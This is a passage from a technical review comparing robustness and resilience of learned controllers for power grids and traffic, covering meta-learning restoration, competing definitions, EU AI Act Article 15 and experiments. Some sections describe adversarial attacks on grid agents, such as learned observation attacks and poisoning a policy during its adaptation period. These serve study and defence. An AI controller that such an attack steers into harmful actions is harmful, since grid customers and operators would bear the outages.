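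A good fallback can change which policy is best, so comparing policies without their fallback can favour the wrong one. Suppose that in every failed hour, operators have a 10 percent chance of restoring service, independent of the policy's own chance. The combined probability of recovery is $1-0.99\times0.9=0.109$ for policy A and $1-0.8\times0.9=0.28$ for policy B. A's losses fall from 417 to 40 hours a year, while B's fall only from 87 to 62. A is now better even without a fixed cost per failure. The fallback makes up for most of A's weakness in recovery, but it does not prevent B's more frequent failures.

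### Learning after deployment

If the grid changes in a way that training did not cover, a frozen policy may never recover by itself. Bennis distinguishes elasticity, a return to an earlier state, from plasticity, a change in the system's structure or its model of the world. Training a policy further after deployment is a form of plasticity. Ordinary training is usually too slow for an emergency, so some researchers use meta-learning, which trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

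Abdeen and colleagues used meta-learning to train a policy that restores critical loads after an extreme event. Their simulated 13-node network is cut off from the main grid and has solar panels, a wind turbine, a battery and a small generator with limited fuel. Every five minutes for six hours, the policy sets how much power to supply to each of 15 loads and how much to take from the battery and generator. The reward is higher for supplying higher-priority loads, and it falls if the policy cuts off a load it had restored or lets voltages leave their limits.

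The training program worked through 32 tasks with different patterns of demand. In each, it tried random changes to the policy's weights and moved the weights towards those that scored well. If $\phi_m$ stands for the weights at the start of task $m$, and $\hat\phi_m$ for the weights learned on it, the next task started from

$$\phi_{m+1}=\phi_m+\frac{1}{m}\big(\hat\phi_m-\phi_m\big).$$

The method starts each new task from the average of the weights learned on all earlier tasks. A policy in the middle of many solutions may need only a small change to solve a new task. This policy adapted in 2 to 4 episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for one that started from scratch.

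Abdeen and colleagues then compared it with other controllers in 15 test scenarios. Model predictive control, a conventional method, solves a new optimisation problem at each step using the latest forecast. MAML is an established form of meta-learning, and a warm start reuses the policy from an earlier task.

| Controller | Average interruption | Load restored | Time to restore 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
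| New meta-learning method | 135.3 min | 96% | 305 min |
| Model predictive control | 184.7 min | 82% | not within 6 hours |
| MAML | 203.5 min | 44% | not within 6 hours |
| Warm start | 230.0 min | 68% | not within 6 hours |

The new method shortened the average interruption by 27 percent compared with model predictive control. A method that restores more load does not always restore it faster. For example, the warm start restored more load than MAML but had longer interruptions.

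Part of the meta-learned policy's advantage over model predictive control probably comes from robustness to bad forecasts rather than from adaptation. In one scenario, model predictive control restored many loads while the wind was strong, then had to disconnect some of them when it weakened. The meta-learned policy restored fewer loads at first and charged the battery. A separate test compared model predictive control with a policy trained by the same kind of learning but without the meta-learning step. Model predictive control scored slightly higher with perfect forecasts (19.98 against 18.95) but lower with forecast errors of 25 percent (12.86 against 16.64).

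The study is encouraging, but it does not show that a policy can adapt to new physical damage, because the tasks varied demand, renewable output and forecast errors while the network's layout stayed fixed during restoration. Each episode represents six hours, so four episodes on a real network would take a day. Operators would have to adapt the policy in a simulator instead, which would need an accurate model of the damaged network when crews may still be looking for the damage.

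### What adaptation risks

Further training can make a policy worse. On six unfamiliar tasks, Abdeen and colleagues compared each method with a policy trained from scratch. MAML ended with a lower reward than that policy on all six, as did a method that starts with simplified tasks. On one task, MAML began 699 points ahead of the policy trained from scratch but finished 16 points behind it. The new method began 69 points behind on that task and finished 10 points ahead, so an operator who judged the two methods by their first attempts would have chosen the one that finished lower.

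Adaptation also makes earlier safety tests less informative, because engineers ran them on a policy with different weights. A policy that has adapted to a small isolated network may perform badly after the network reconnects to the main grid. An attacker who can falsify measurements could use the adaptation period to train the policy to respond harmfully, and it would continue to do so after the attack ends.

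Garcés and colleagues note that conventional adaptive controllers, which adjust their settings by a fixed rule, depend on assumptions about the system's structure and on sufficient excitation, meaning signals that vary enough to reveal how the system now behaves. In an emergency, operators try to keep conditions steady, so the signals may vary too little for the controller to learn much. Experiments would provide more information, but they could also disconnect customers whose power has just been restored.

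Operators can reduce these risks by training a copy of the policy in a simulator, repeating the original safety tests on it, and keeping the old version ready in case the new one performs badly. The fallback has to keep the service running until this work is complete.

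## How engineers, standards and law relate robustness to resilience

Engineers disagree about whether "resilience" includes withstanding a disturbance or only recovering from it, and the difference can matter in a contract. If a utility orders a "resilient" controller, one supplier might deliver a policy that rarely fails and another a policy that fails every week but restarts within a minute, and both could claim to have met the order.

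In *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026) found 484 different conceptualisations of resilience in 88 review papers on systems in which people and technology depend on each other, such as power stations and railways. Four elements recur: something worth keeping, a harmful event, an action, and a limit on the action. For example, an operator keeps hospitals supplied during a storm by rerouting power within the lines' thermal limits. Vert and Sharpanskykh conclude that many apparently conflicting definitions are complementary. They are probably right about the general idea, but the four elements fit both suppliers' controllers equally well, so agreeing on them would not settle the contract.

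### Robustness as a part of resilience

Michel Bruneau's group, which introduced the lost area in a 2003 earthquake study, gave resilience four properties. Robustness is the strength to withstand a given level of stress without losing function. Redundancy is the availability of substitutes for damaged parts. Resourcefulness is the ability to identify problems, set priorities and mobilise people and equipment. Rapidity is the ability to restore function promptly. After an earthquake, a town's power supply might depend on transformers that stayed upright, a second line into the area, a crew that knows which hospital to reconnect first, and how fast that crew works. On the service curve, robustness determines how far service falls and rapidity determines how soon it returns. Redundancy and resourcefulness can improve both.

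David Woods, who studies how organisations handle surprise, sorted the uses of "resilience" differently in *Four Concepts for Resilience* (2015). Some people mean rebound, the return to normal after a shock. Others use it as a synonym for robustness. A third group means "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch rather than collapse when events go beyond what the system was designed for. The fourth meaning is the ability of a network or organisation to keep adapting over many years.

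Bruneau lists robustness as one part of resilience, whereas Woods lists it as one of several competing meanings of the word. Woods objected to this meaning because robustness covers disturbances that designers have modelled, and surprises fall outside the model. Suppose engineers have trained a grid policy on every single-line outage, and a storm takes out three lines. The policy's robustness to single outages may then be of little use. Supply depends on whether the control room can call in staff, borrow reserves from a neighbouring grid and switch by hand. Woods calls this ability graceful extensibility.

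### Choosing which events to withstand

Zhu and Başar treat robustness and resilience as separate properties. Robustness covers events the system should withstand, which they call "inelastic", and resilience covers events after which the system may fail and then recover, which they call "elastic". Many events could go in either group, and the designer has to choose. A grid built to the N-1 criterion withstands the loss of any one component and relies on recovery if it loses two. For a critical site such as a military base, the designer may decide to pay for a system that withstands the loss of two.

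Zhu and Başar describe this choice as dividing a list of events so that the total cost over some period is as low as possible. In the simplest version, where the events do not affect each other, the designer minimises

$$\sum_{e\in E_W} c_e+\sum_{e\in E_F} n_e\,\ell_e .$$

$E_W$ is the set of events to withstand, and $E_F$ is the set of events to recover from. An event $e$ belongs in $E_W$ if $c_e < n_e\ell_e$, where $c_e$ is the cost of preparing for the event, $n_e$ is how often it is likely to happen in the period, and $\ell_e$ is the loss and repair cost each time.

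Suppose a region expects 50 single-line outages in ten years, and each would cost 0.4 million euros if it interrupted supply. The expected loss is 20 million, so it makes sense to spend 6 million on spare capacity that prevents the interruptions. Two particular lines fail together once in 40 years, at a cost of 20 million. The expected loss over ten years is 5 million, so a third line at 30 million is not worth building. If the two lines supply a hospital district and losing both would cost 200 million, the expected loss rises to 50 million and the third line becomes worthwhile.

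This approach is useful because it makes designers state which failures they accept. But it needs a list of events with frequencies, and Woods is concerned with events that nobody has listed. Zhu and Başar leave those to resilience by default, since nobody can prepare specifically for an unforeseen event. Robustness and resilience also overlap in practice. A third line built to withstand one outage gives crews another route when they restore power after a different one, which is why Zhu and Başar call robustness a precursor to resilience.

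### When protection against known faults makes things worse

Robustness can also hinder resilience. Yu and colleagues distinguish "specified" resilience, which concerns particular functions and disturbances, from "general" resilience, which covers all kinds of disturbances, including unexpected ones. Close to a system's normal state, specified resilience and robustness are the same. Yu and colleagues see no conceptual conflict between robustness and resilience, but they warn that in practice an operator who relies on robustness alone may suffer a catastrophic failure when a different hazard arrives.

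This can happen when small failures no longer expose weak points. Yu and colleagues give the example of a city whose districts occasionally lose their water supply. Each failure leads to the repair of that district's pipes, and the repairs can protect the whole city from a major failure. A controller that compensates for every small fault could remove this benefit unless it also reports those faults.

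Yu and colleagues therefore want designers to combine "fail-safe" design, meant to prevent failure, with "safe-fail" design, meant to limit the harm from failures that will still happen. Many engineers, however, call a machine fail-safe if it stops safely when it fails, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues mean by safe-fail.

The conflict can arise in learned policies, but it is not inevitable. Experiments by Korkmaz and by Pan and colleagues suggest that preparing a policy for one disturbance can help it against similar ones but weaken it against very different ones.

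A deeper disagreement is about the state a system should return to. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling discussed the spruce budworm, an insect whose outbreaks periodically kill much of the mature fir in eastern Canadian forests. Insect and tree numbers fluctuate widely without settling at an equilibrium, yet the forest persists. Holling called the ability to return to an equilibrium "stability" and the ability to absorb change and persist "resilience". In 1996 he renamed the first "engineering resilience", measured by how fast a system returns to equilibrium, and the second "ecological resilience", measured by how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime.

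Engineering resilience and ecological resilience can rank controllers differently. Suppose one voltage controller corrects small deviations in 10 seconds but loses control if the voltage drops by more than 5 percent. Another takes a minute but keeps control during drops of up to 12 percent. The first has more engineering resilience and the second more ecological resilience.

Holling's distinction also affects how engineers should score recovery. Suppose a storm cuts a region's links to the main grid, and a controller divides the region into islands that supply themselves for a week. Customers keep their power, but the grid has not returned to its original state. Engineers would count this as a failure to recover if they scored recovery by the grid's original layout, but not if they scored it by service. Yu and colleagues point out that a resilient regime, meaning one that persists, can be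 bad for people. A blackout that returns after every attempt to restart the grid is resilient in this sense.

### Whether a policy's robustness is a kind of resilience

The argument for treating robustness as part of resilience is that a household wants electricity and doesn't care whether the grid withstood a fault or recovered from it before anyone noticed. A policy that prevents a three-hour, 40-percentage-point drop in supply saves 120 percentage-point hours, as does one that allows a 40-point drop but restores supply three hours sooner. Withstanding a fault is therefore one way to keep a service going, and it makes sense to judge both policies by the service level.

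This argument applies to the service, however, which depends on more than the policy. Suppose policy C fails in 20 percent of disturbances, but its failures are obvious, so the fallback takes over in 95 percent of them. The service then suffers in 1 percent of disturbances. Policy D fails in only 5 percent of disturbances, but it proposes wrong actions with high confidence, and the fallback catches only half of its failures. The service then suffers in 2.5 percent of disturbances, so it is less resilient with D even though D is the more robust policy. Zhu and Başar argue more generally that resilient subsystems do not guarantee a resilient whole. A policy's robustness is better described as a contribution to resilience, and engineers can measure that contribution only with the rest of the control system in place.

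Opponents of the broad definition say that a single term obscures whether a system lacks robustness or the ability to recover. Suppose "resilience" means the average share of demand supplied during the day of a storm. With one controller, supply falls to 90 percent for the whole day. With another, the whole area loses power for 2 hours and 24 minutes and then has full power again. Both score 90 percent. If the utility instead required at least 80 percent at every moment and full supply within four hours, the first controller would fail the recovery requirement and the second would fail the robustness requirement.

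The objection is a good reason to reject a single resilience score, but a weaker reason to give up the broad meaning of "resilience". A utility can use the word for the goal and still set separate requirements for the parts.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

European law separates the parts differently. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

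Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them, but it does not prescribe a metric. For a switching policy, a supplier might report how often the policy agrees with an expert or how many days it completes without a blackout, and the two can give very different impressions. Article 15 has no matching requirement to declare robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

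Article 15(4), on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This would cover a broken meter or a power line lost in a storm. Technical redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, is one way to meet this requirement. The Act therefore explains robustness in terms of resilience, the reverse of Bruneau's approach.

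Article 15(5) covers attacks under cybersecurity. The system must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Such attacks include poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

Article 15's paragraph on attacks covers recovery through the words "respond to" and "resolve". Its paragraph on accidents mentions only backup and fail-safe plans, and neither paragraph sets a time limit for restoring service. A provider could probably comply with the wording of Article 15 without measuring how long a controller takes to restore supply after a storm.

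Nolte and colleagues trace this division through the drafting of the Act. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines counted resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and a 2020 White Paper treated it in much the same way. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved resistance to attack under cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still follows the earlier usage, in which technical robustness includes resistance to attempts to alter a system.

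### Problems in applying the article

Nolte and colleagues' first criticism is that the AI Act separates deliberate threats to cybersecurity from accidental ones, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act covers both. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, so a provider might use a certificate based on one definition of cybersecurity to satisfy a requirement based on another. The distinction is also hard for an operator to apply during an event. When a current reading suddenly drops to zero, nobody may know for hours whether a fault or an intruder caused it, and the controller has to respond in the meantime.

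The required level is also unclear. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but Article 15(4) requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as explaining the first. The provider may still balance robustness against other requirements, and acceptable risk may remain. Nolte and colleagues also note that the wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because providers have more control over their own systems' faults than over what attackers do. For a power grid, one might argue for the reverse, since an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose the worst moment.

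Their criticism of metrics is the most relevant to learned controllers. Machine-learning researchers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on normal data and accuracy on disturbed data, so a provider who chooses the accuracy metric also influences how robust the system appears. De Jong and colleagues' plain network, for example, looks fragile under unfamiliar outages if judged by its agreement with the expert, but fairly robust if judged by the number of days it completed.

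Nolte and colleagues also find it unclear what "consistent" performance means. One option is to measure how much accuracy or robustness varies over time and count low variance as consistent. But a policy that performs equally badly every month also has low variance, so an operator would need a minimum level of performance as well.

The Act regulates whole AI systems, while most machine-learning research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that assessors should examine each component and then combine the results. The example of policies C and D suggests that combining the results is the difficult part, because the outcome depends on whether the fallback detects the policy's particular mistakes, which separate tests of the policy and the fallback would not show.

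Article 15(4) has a similar gap on feedback loops. It mentions them only for systems that continue to learn after deployment and whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. But a frozen policy also influences its later inputs, because its switching actions change the flows it handles next. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of frozen models may still have to address such loops, since they can reduce accuracy.

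Article 15(4) requires both technical and organisational measures for robustness, but Article 15(5) requires only technical solutions, with no organisational measures such as staff training or access rules. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take organisational measures to ensure they follow its instructions, which partly closes this gap.

### Which infrastructure controllers the rules cover

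The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

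Many controllers will be outside the rules even then. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the infrastructure in Annex III as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system in these sectors is high-risk only if it is intended to be used as a "safety component". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this test as narrow because the Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions together.

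Under the Omnibus, a system is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. DLA Piper suggests that an AI feature that reduces a plant's energy use may fall outside the definition if its failure only wastes energy, and contrasts it with a feature that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down.

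A congestion-management policy is harder to classify, because the same neural network could be high-risk in one control room and not in another. If it switches lines without human approval, it would probably count as high-risk, since one bad action could start a blackout that affects hospitals and traffic signals. This would probably be so even if its provider described its purpose as reducing the cost of redispatch, which is an efficiency aim. If the policy only advises a dispatcher, and a reliable filter checks every proposal, its failure is less likely to endanger anyone, so it might not count.

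Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A policy that the grid depended on for routine operation would not fit that description. But recitals are not binding in the way articles are, so the Omnibus's rule on dangerous failures would probably carry more weight.

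Systems that enter service before the rules start are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore install a frozen policy in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting Article 15. This gives the operator a reason to leave the policy unchanged, even if changes in the grid mean it needs retraining. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining alone would be a significant change in design.

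The rules for factories are different because the Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. None of these exemptions affects sector rules such as the N-1 criterion, which a grid operator must meet whether a person, an optimiser or a learned policy chooses the switching action.

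### Technical standards and American guidance

Providers will probably rely on technical standards to decide what counts as robust enough. The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and resilience as the ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident. Zhu and Başar distinguish the two terms in a similar way. But "any circumstances" is too broad for a real controller, so the definition of robustness still needs a disturbance set, which specifies the disturbances under which the controller must maintain its performance.

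ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for proving mathematically that a neural network has a stated property. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), explains the main properties in its guide to the robustness requirement. Stability and sensitivity concern how much an output may change when the inputs change. Relevance concerns which inputs influenced the output. Reachability concerns whether the decisions of a system that acts repeatedly on its surroundings can lead to particular goals or failures.

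Reachability is the most useful of these for a controller, because it takes account of the effects of earlier actions. Suppose a policy aims to keep a line at 90 percent of its limit, and $x_t$ is the deviation from that target in percentage points. In each five-minute step, the policy halves the deviation, and changes in wind and demand add a disturbance $w_t$ of at most 4 points in either direction:

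$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 4 .$$

If the deviation starts below 8 points, it can never exceed 8, because half of 8, plus 4, is 8. The loading therefore stays at or below 98 percent, which proves robustness to every disturbance in the set. If the disturbance could be 6 points, the bound on the deviation would be 12, and the line could overload.

The same calculation can prove recovery. If an outage pushes the loading to 110 percent, the worst possible values over the next three steps are 104, 101 and 99.5 percent, so the overload ends within 15 minutes. A method that the standard classifies under robustness can therefore also limit recovery time, if the model of the grid is still correct after the outage. Such proofs are much harder for a real grid, which has far more variables and less simple flows.

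AESIA also warns that robustness proofs are often local. A proof that an image classifier still recognises one photograph of a car after a 5-degree rotation does not cover other photographs. Similarly, a proof that a grid policy tolerates small meter errors at noon on one winter day may not apply that evening.

The Spanish guide treats robustness as preserving a system's accuracy throughout its lifecycle, especially on new inputs from its intended domain. The system may need to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when it is outside safe limits. This is sensible for one of the guide's examples, a program that detects false reports, because a person can read the reports instead. A power grid keeps running after its controller stops, so the controller can be interrupted safely only if a fallback is ready to take over.

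Two European standards will cover Article 15 in more detail. AESIA expects prEN 18229-2 to be the main standard for assessing accuracy and robustness, but it was still under development in December 2025. The draft on attacks, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each type of attack. It requires adversarial tests to specify what the attacker is assumed to know. The draft covers organisational as well as technical measures, which would partly answer Nolte and colleagues' criticism, although its annex of organisational controls is only a recommendation.

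If the standards are separate, engineers might test an accidental line outage under one standard and a deliberate outage of the same line under the other. Simulating both on the same controller and reporting the results together would be more efficient.

The American approach is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, places accuracy and robustness under the heading "valid and reliable" and groups resilience with security under a separate heading. It uses "resilience" both for withstanding unexpected events and for returning to normal function afterwards. The table compares the main uses of these words.

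| Source | Withstanding accidents | Withstanding attacks | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruneau's group | robustness and redundancy, as parts of resilience | no separate term | rapidity and resourcefulness, as parts of resilience |
| Zhu and Başar | robustness | resilience, if the opponent is hidden and strategic | resilience |
| AI Act, Article 15 | robustness | cybersecurity | backup plans under robustness, response to attacks under cybersecurity |
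| ISO/IEC 22989 | robustness | no separate term | resilience |
| NIST framework | robustness or resilience | security and resilience | resilience |

NIST is preparing guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, proposes to harmonise definitions across AI and infrastructure. The guidance would cover adversarial robustness, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, which means losing performance gradually instead of all at once. One example in the note is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. The note does not propose a limit on how long service may take to return, so a utility that wants one would have to write it into the contract.

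## Experiments that measured several properties on the same controllers

Researchers can only learn whether a robust controller also tends to recover well by measuring both properties on the same controller, and few have done so. The two most useful studies are from 2025. One examined a single power-grid agent in detail, and the other compared thousands of trained controllers, including some for voltage control and traffic.

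### A grid agent with false readings

Tjhay and colleagues tested one learned agent for congestion management on a 14-node grid in the simulator Grid2Op. They ran 35 episodes of up to four weeks each (8,064 five-minute steps) and compared how the agent behaved when its observations were correct and when they were altered. Test programs called perturbation agents altered the observations but not the grid itself, so any damage came from the agent's own decisions.

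The experiment uses three perturbation agents. The first introduces random faults at various rates, as failing meters might. The second chooses more harmful changes by using gradients, which indicate how strongly the policy's output responds to a small change in each input. The third is a policy trained to do damage. The first agent represents accidents and the other two represent attackers, so the experiment measures both robustness and adversarial robustness on the same controller.

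The robustness metrics cover lost reward, changed actions, survival and reward per action. Suppose the agent normally earns a total reward $G_0$ and survives $T_0$ steps, and that with altered observations it earns $G_u$ and survives $T_u$. The shares it keeps are

$$\frac{G_u}{G_0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{T_u}{T_0}.$$

A changed action is one the agent would not have taken with correct readings. It isn't necessarily bad, because several switching actions may relieve the same line. Reward per action indicates how much the agent achieves each time it intervenes.

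Tjhay and colleagues measure recovery by comparing the reward curve with the curve from an undisturbed run. They record how often the reward drops, how long it takes to fall and to return, and the area between the two curves. They also measure how similar the grid's state is to its state in the undisturbed run.

The agent mostly kept more than 90 percent of its normal reward and survival time under random faults and the gradient-based attack, but less than 30 percent of both under the learned attack. Since a full run was four weeks, the agent survived less than eight and a half days on average under the learned attack.

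The difference between the two attacks is harder to interpret because only the learned attacker can blank out readings or replace them with values beyond the test's 10 percent limit on changes. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger interference rather than better choices. The result is still worrying, since real meters do go blank.

### Where the grid measurements disagree

Some figures in the paper's tables look odd at first. The explanations below are this report's interpretation of those tables, not findings that Tjhay and colleagues report.

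The learned attack caused the fewest drops in reward, 0.38 per 1,000 steps, although survival was worst under it. This is probably because failed episodes end early, and an agent that has a blackout after its first drop cannot have a second. If the rate counts only steps that the agent survived, 0.38 means one drop about every 2,600 steps, or nine days, which is longer than the average run. A low number of drops can therefore be a sign of fragility.

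Reward per action has a similar weakness, because it can rise even when an attack makes the agent perform worse. It rose above 120 percent of its normal level under one attack. To see how this could happen, suppose an agent normally earns 1,000 points with 100 actions. If false readings hide some overloads, it might take only 75 actions and earn 930 points. Its reward per action would rise from 10 to 12.4, even though it lost 7 percent of its reward and failed to respond to several overloads.

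The lost area also does not grow steadily as random faults become more frequent, as one would expect it to. Early endings could again be the reason. If two agents each lose 10 points per step, one that lasts 500 steps accumulates a lost area of 5,000, while one that causes a blackout after 100 steps accumulates 1,000, unless the calculation adds a loss for the missing steps. Chance may also be a cause, since a few blackouts at unlucky moments can change an average over 35 episodes considerably.

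The learned attack led to the longest restoration time when recovery was measured by the similarity of states (1,057 steps, or about three and a half days), but not when it was measured by reward. Both results can be right, because a single different switching action can lead the grid to a different layout that may supply everyone just as well. Reward would then recover long before the grid returned to its original state. The similarity of states is probably the less useful measure for an operator who cares about service, although a grid that stays far from its planned layout may have less spare capacity for the next fault.

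The experiment is strong evidence that this agent was vulnerable to a learned attacker, but weaker evidence about how it recovered. Because it tested only one agent, it can't show whether more robust controllers also tend to recover better.

### 82,620 measurements of cooperating controllers

Li and colleagues addressed that question with a much larger experiment. They trained groups of policies that have to cooperate, and measured each group in normal conditions, during a disturbance, and after one. They call nominal performance "cooperation".

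In the voltage tasks, each policy controls an inverter, the device that connects a solar installation to the grid. The policy adjusts reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that transfers no net energy but affects voltage. The smallest network has 33 nodes and 6 inverters, and the largest has 322 nodes and 38 inverters. Each policy observes only its own zone, but the voltage there also depends on the other policies' actions.

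Only one of the three traffic tasks resembles the work of an infrastructure operator. In it, 25 policies control the signals of a synthetic five-by-five street grid. In the other two, cars adjust their speed to the car ahead. Li and colleagues left out a more realistic task with 28 intersections in Monaco, because its intersections differ in what their policies observe and can do. Another 12 of the 18 tasks involve robotic hands and small flying robots, so only four tasks in total resemble an infrastructure operator's work.

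For each task, Li and colleagues started from default training settings and changed one of 15 settings at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version with five random seeds and evaluated it in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after one. The total is

$$5\times 27\times 18\times 34 = 82{,}620 .$$

This is the number of evaluations. The number of separately trained groups is 3,060, which is 27 times smaller but still far more than in any of the grid studies.

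Six of the 13 disturbances affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes the environment. The disturbances to observations and to actions are of the same three types: random noise, an attack that does as much harm as possible at each moment, and an attacker that has learned to cause harm over a longer period. Each type has a mild form that affects every policy and a stronger form that affects only one. Eight of the 13 disturbances are attacks, but Li and colleagues count performance under all of them as robustness.

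The environmental test for voltage control is likely flawed. It reasonably varies solar output and demand by up to 30 percent, but it also varies the voltage limits. The upper limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 times the normal voltage, and the lower limit from 0.65 to 1.25 times. If the program draws the two limits independently, the upper limit will be below the lower one about 41 percent of the time, and no controller could satisfy both. Because the test reports the worst of 50 runs, its result may reflect an impossible requirement more than a lack of robustness.

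### Performance during and after a disturbance

Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected return while disturbance $u$ continues:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Their resilience score starts from a state $s_u$ that the disturbance has produced, at time $t_u$, and then removes the disturbance:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

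In the first formula, $u$ affects every step, but in the second it affects only the starting point. Suppose noisy meters cause a group of inverters to push the voltage too high. The robustness score covers the period when the meters are noisy, and the resilience score covers what happens once the meters work again but the voltage is still too high.

The second formula measures recovery, but the result also depends partly on robustness, because the starting states come from the controllers' own disturbed runs. A group that lets the voltage move less during the disturbance has less to recover from afterwards, so robust controllers should look better at recovery than they would if all controllers started from the same state.

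Even so, Li and colleagues found policies with one property but not the other. In a task where two flying robots each have to reach a target, the robots were good at recovery but not robust. They reached their targets after an attack on their observations ended. While the attack continued, they reached roughly the right area but could not hold their positions, because each false observation led to a small steering error.

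In the other case, two robots share a target in a space with obstacles. They still reached it when the obstacles became larger and more numerous, with only minor collisions. But when they started from a disturbed state close to the target, one accelerated too quickly, overshot and had to turn back, and neither then settled precisely on the target. They were robust but poor at recovery. (The paper's appendix has the headings of these two cases the wrong way round, judging by its own definitions.)

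The second failure is surprising because the robots started closer to their target than usual. Li and colleagues attribute it to state aliasing, in which situations that look alike to a policy require different actions. The robots had learned to accelerate over a long approach, and did the same over a short one. A voltage controller trained mostly on large corrections could make a similar mistake when it needs only a small one after a fault, even though it starts near normal conditions.

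### Whether better normal performance helps

The earlier comparisons of accuracy and robustness on power grids involved only three to five models, but Li and colleagues had enough controllers to calculate meaningful correlations. Under mild disturbances, groups that performed better in normal conditions also tended to be more robust and to recover better. Both correlations weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Robustness and recovery were also only weakly correlated under large disturbances.

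The paper gives coefficients of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience in this analysis. They appear to measure how closely the weakening follows a straight line as damage increases, not how strongly either property correlates with nominal performance.

Some weakening would occur even if no controller had to sacrifice robustness for performance. Suppose two controllers normally score 90 and 70. A mild disturbance might reduce their scores to 80 and 62 and leave their order clear. A severe one might reduce both to about 5, and which one scores higher is then random. The finding is good evidence that normal performance is a poor guide to performance in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that improving normal performance worsens performance in a crisis.

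The pattern was also less regular for disturbed actions, where the straight-line trend for robustness was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues excluded policies trained with the MADDPG method, which coped unusually well with disturbed actions. Excluding a method after seeing its results weakens the evidence, but MADDPG may be an exception because it adds noise to the policies' actions throughout training, which gives them practice at coping with disturbances.

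### From one disturbance to another

That practice helped against disturbances to actions but not to observations, a typical result. Controllers that did well under one disturbance to observations tended to do well under the others, but performance was much less correlated across disturbances to observations, actions and the environment. It was also much less correlated between disturbances to the whole group and disturbances to one member. A group that tolerated small errors in every inverter's readings could fail when a single inverter's readings had large errors.

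Li and colleagues call these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", which goes a little too far. Their statistical test shows that correlations between categories are lower than correlations within them, not that they are zero. A controller's robustness to noise may still be weak evidence that it can handle other problems. But a supplier who has tested a controller only with noisy meters has not shown that it can handle a stuck breaker, and running both tests takes little effort compared with dealing with a failure in operation.

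*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark for traffic signals, supports the same conclusion. It trained controllers in one simulated environment, moved them to another that differed in a known way, and measured average travel time before and after the move, across 33 kinds of difference and 10 street networks. Performance fell under every category of difference. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds before a signal change took effect did the most harm, while failed sensors did the least harm of the observation problems.

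They also tried 18 remedies. For delayed signals, some remedies worked on all the networks tested. For most other problems, a remedy that helped on one network could make things worse on another, and sometimes every remedy was worse than doing nothing. The best remedies usually estimated the missing information, such as the true number of cars when a sensor was noisy. Training with randomised conditions was generally less effective, although the main comparison used only one run per setting. The benchmark includes no attacks and does not measure recovery after a disturbance ends.

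### What better training settings achieved

Li and colleagues found that designers can often improve several properties at once, even if robustness to one disturbance does not carry over to others. Choosing the best combination of training settings for each task improved nominal performance by 52.60 percent on average, robustness by 34.78 percent and resilience by 60.34 percent.

The scale needs some explanation. The study measures the effect of a setting relative to what default training had achieved:

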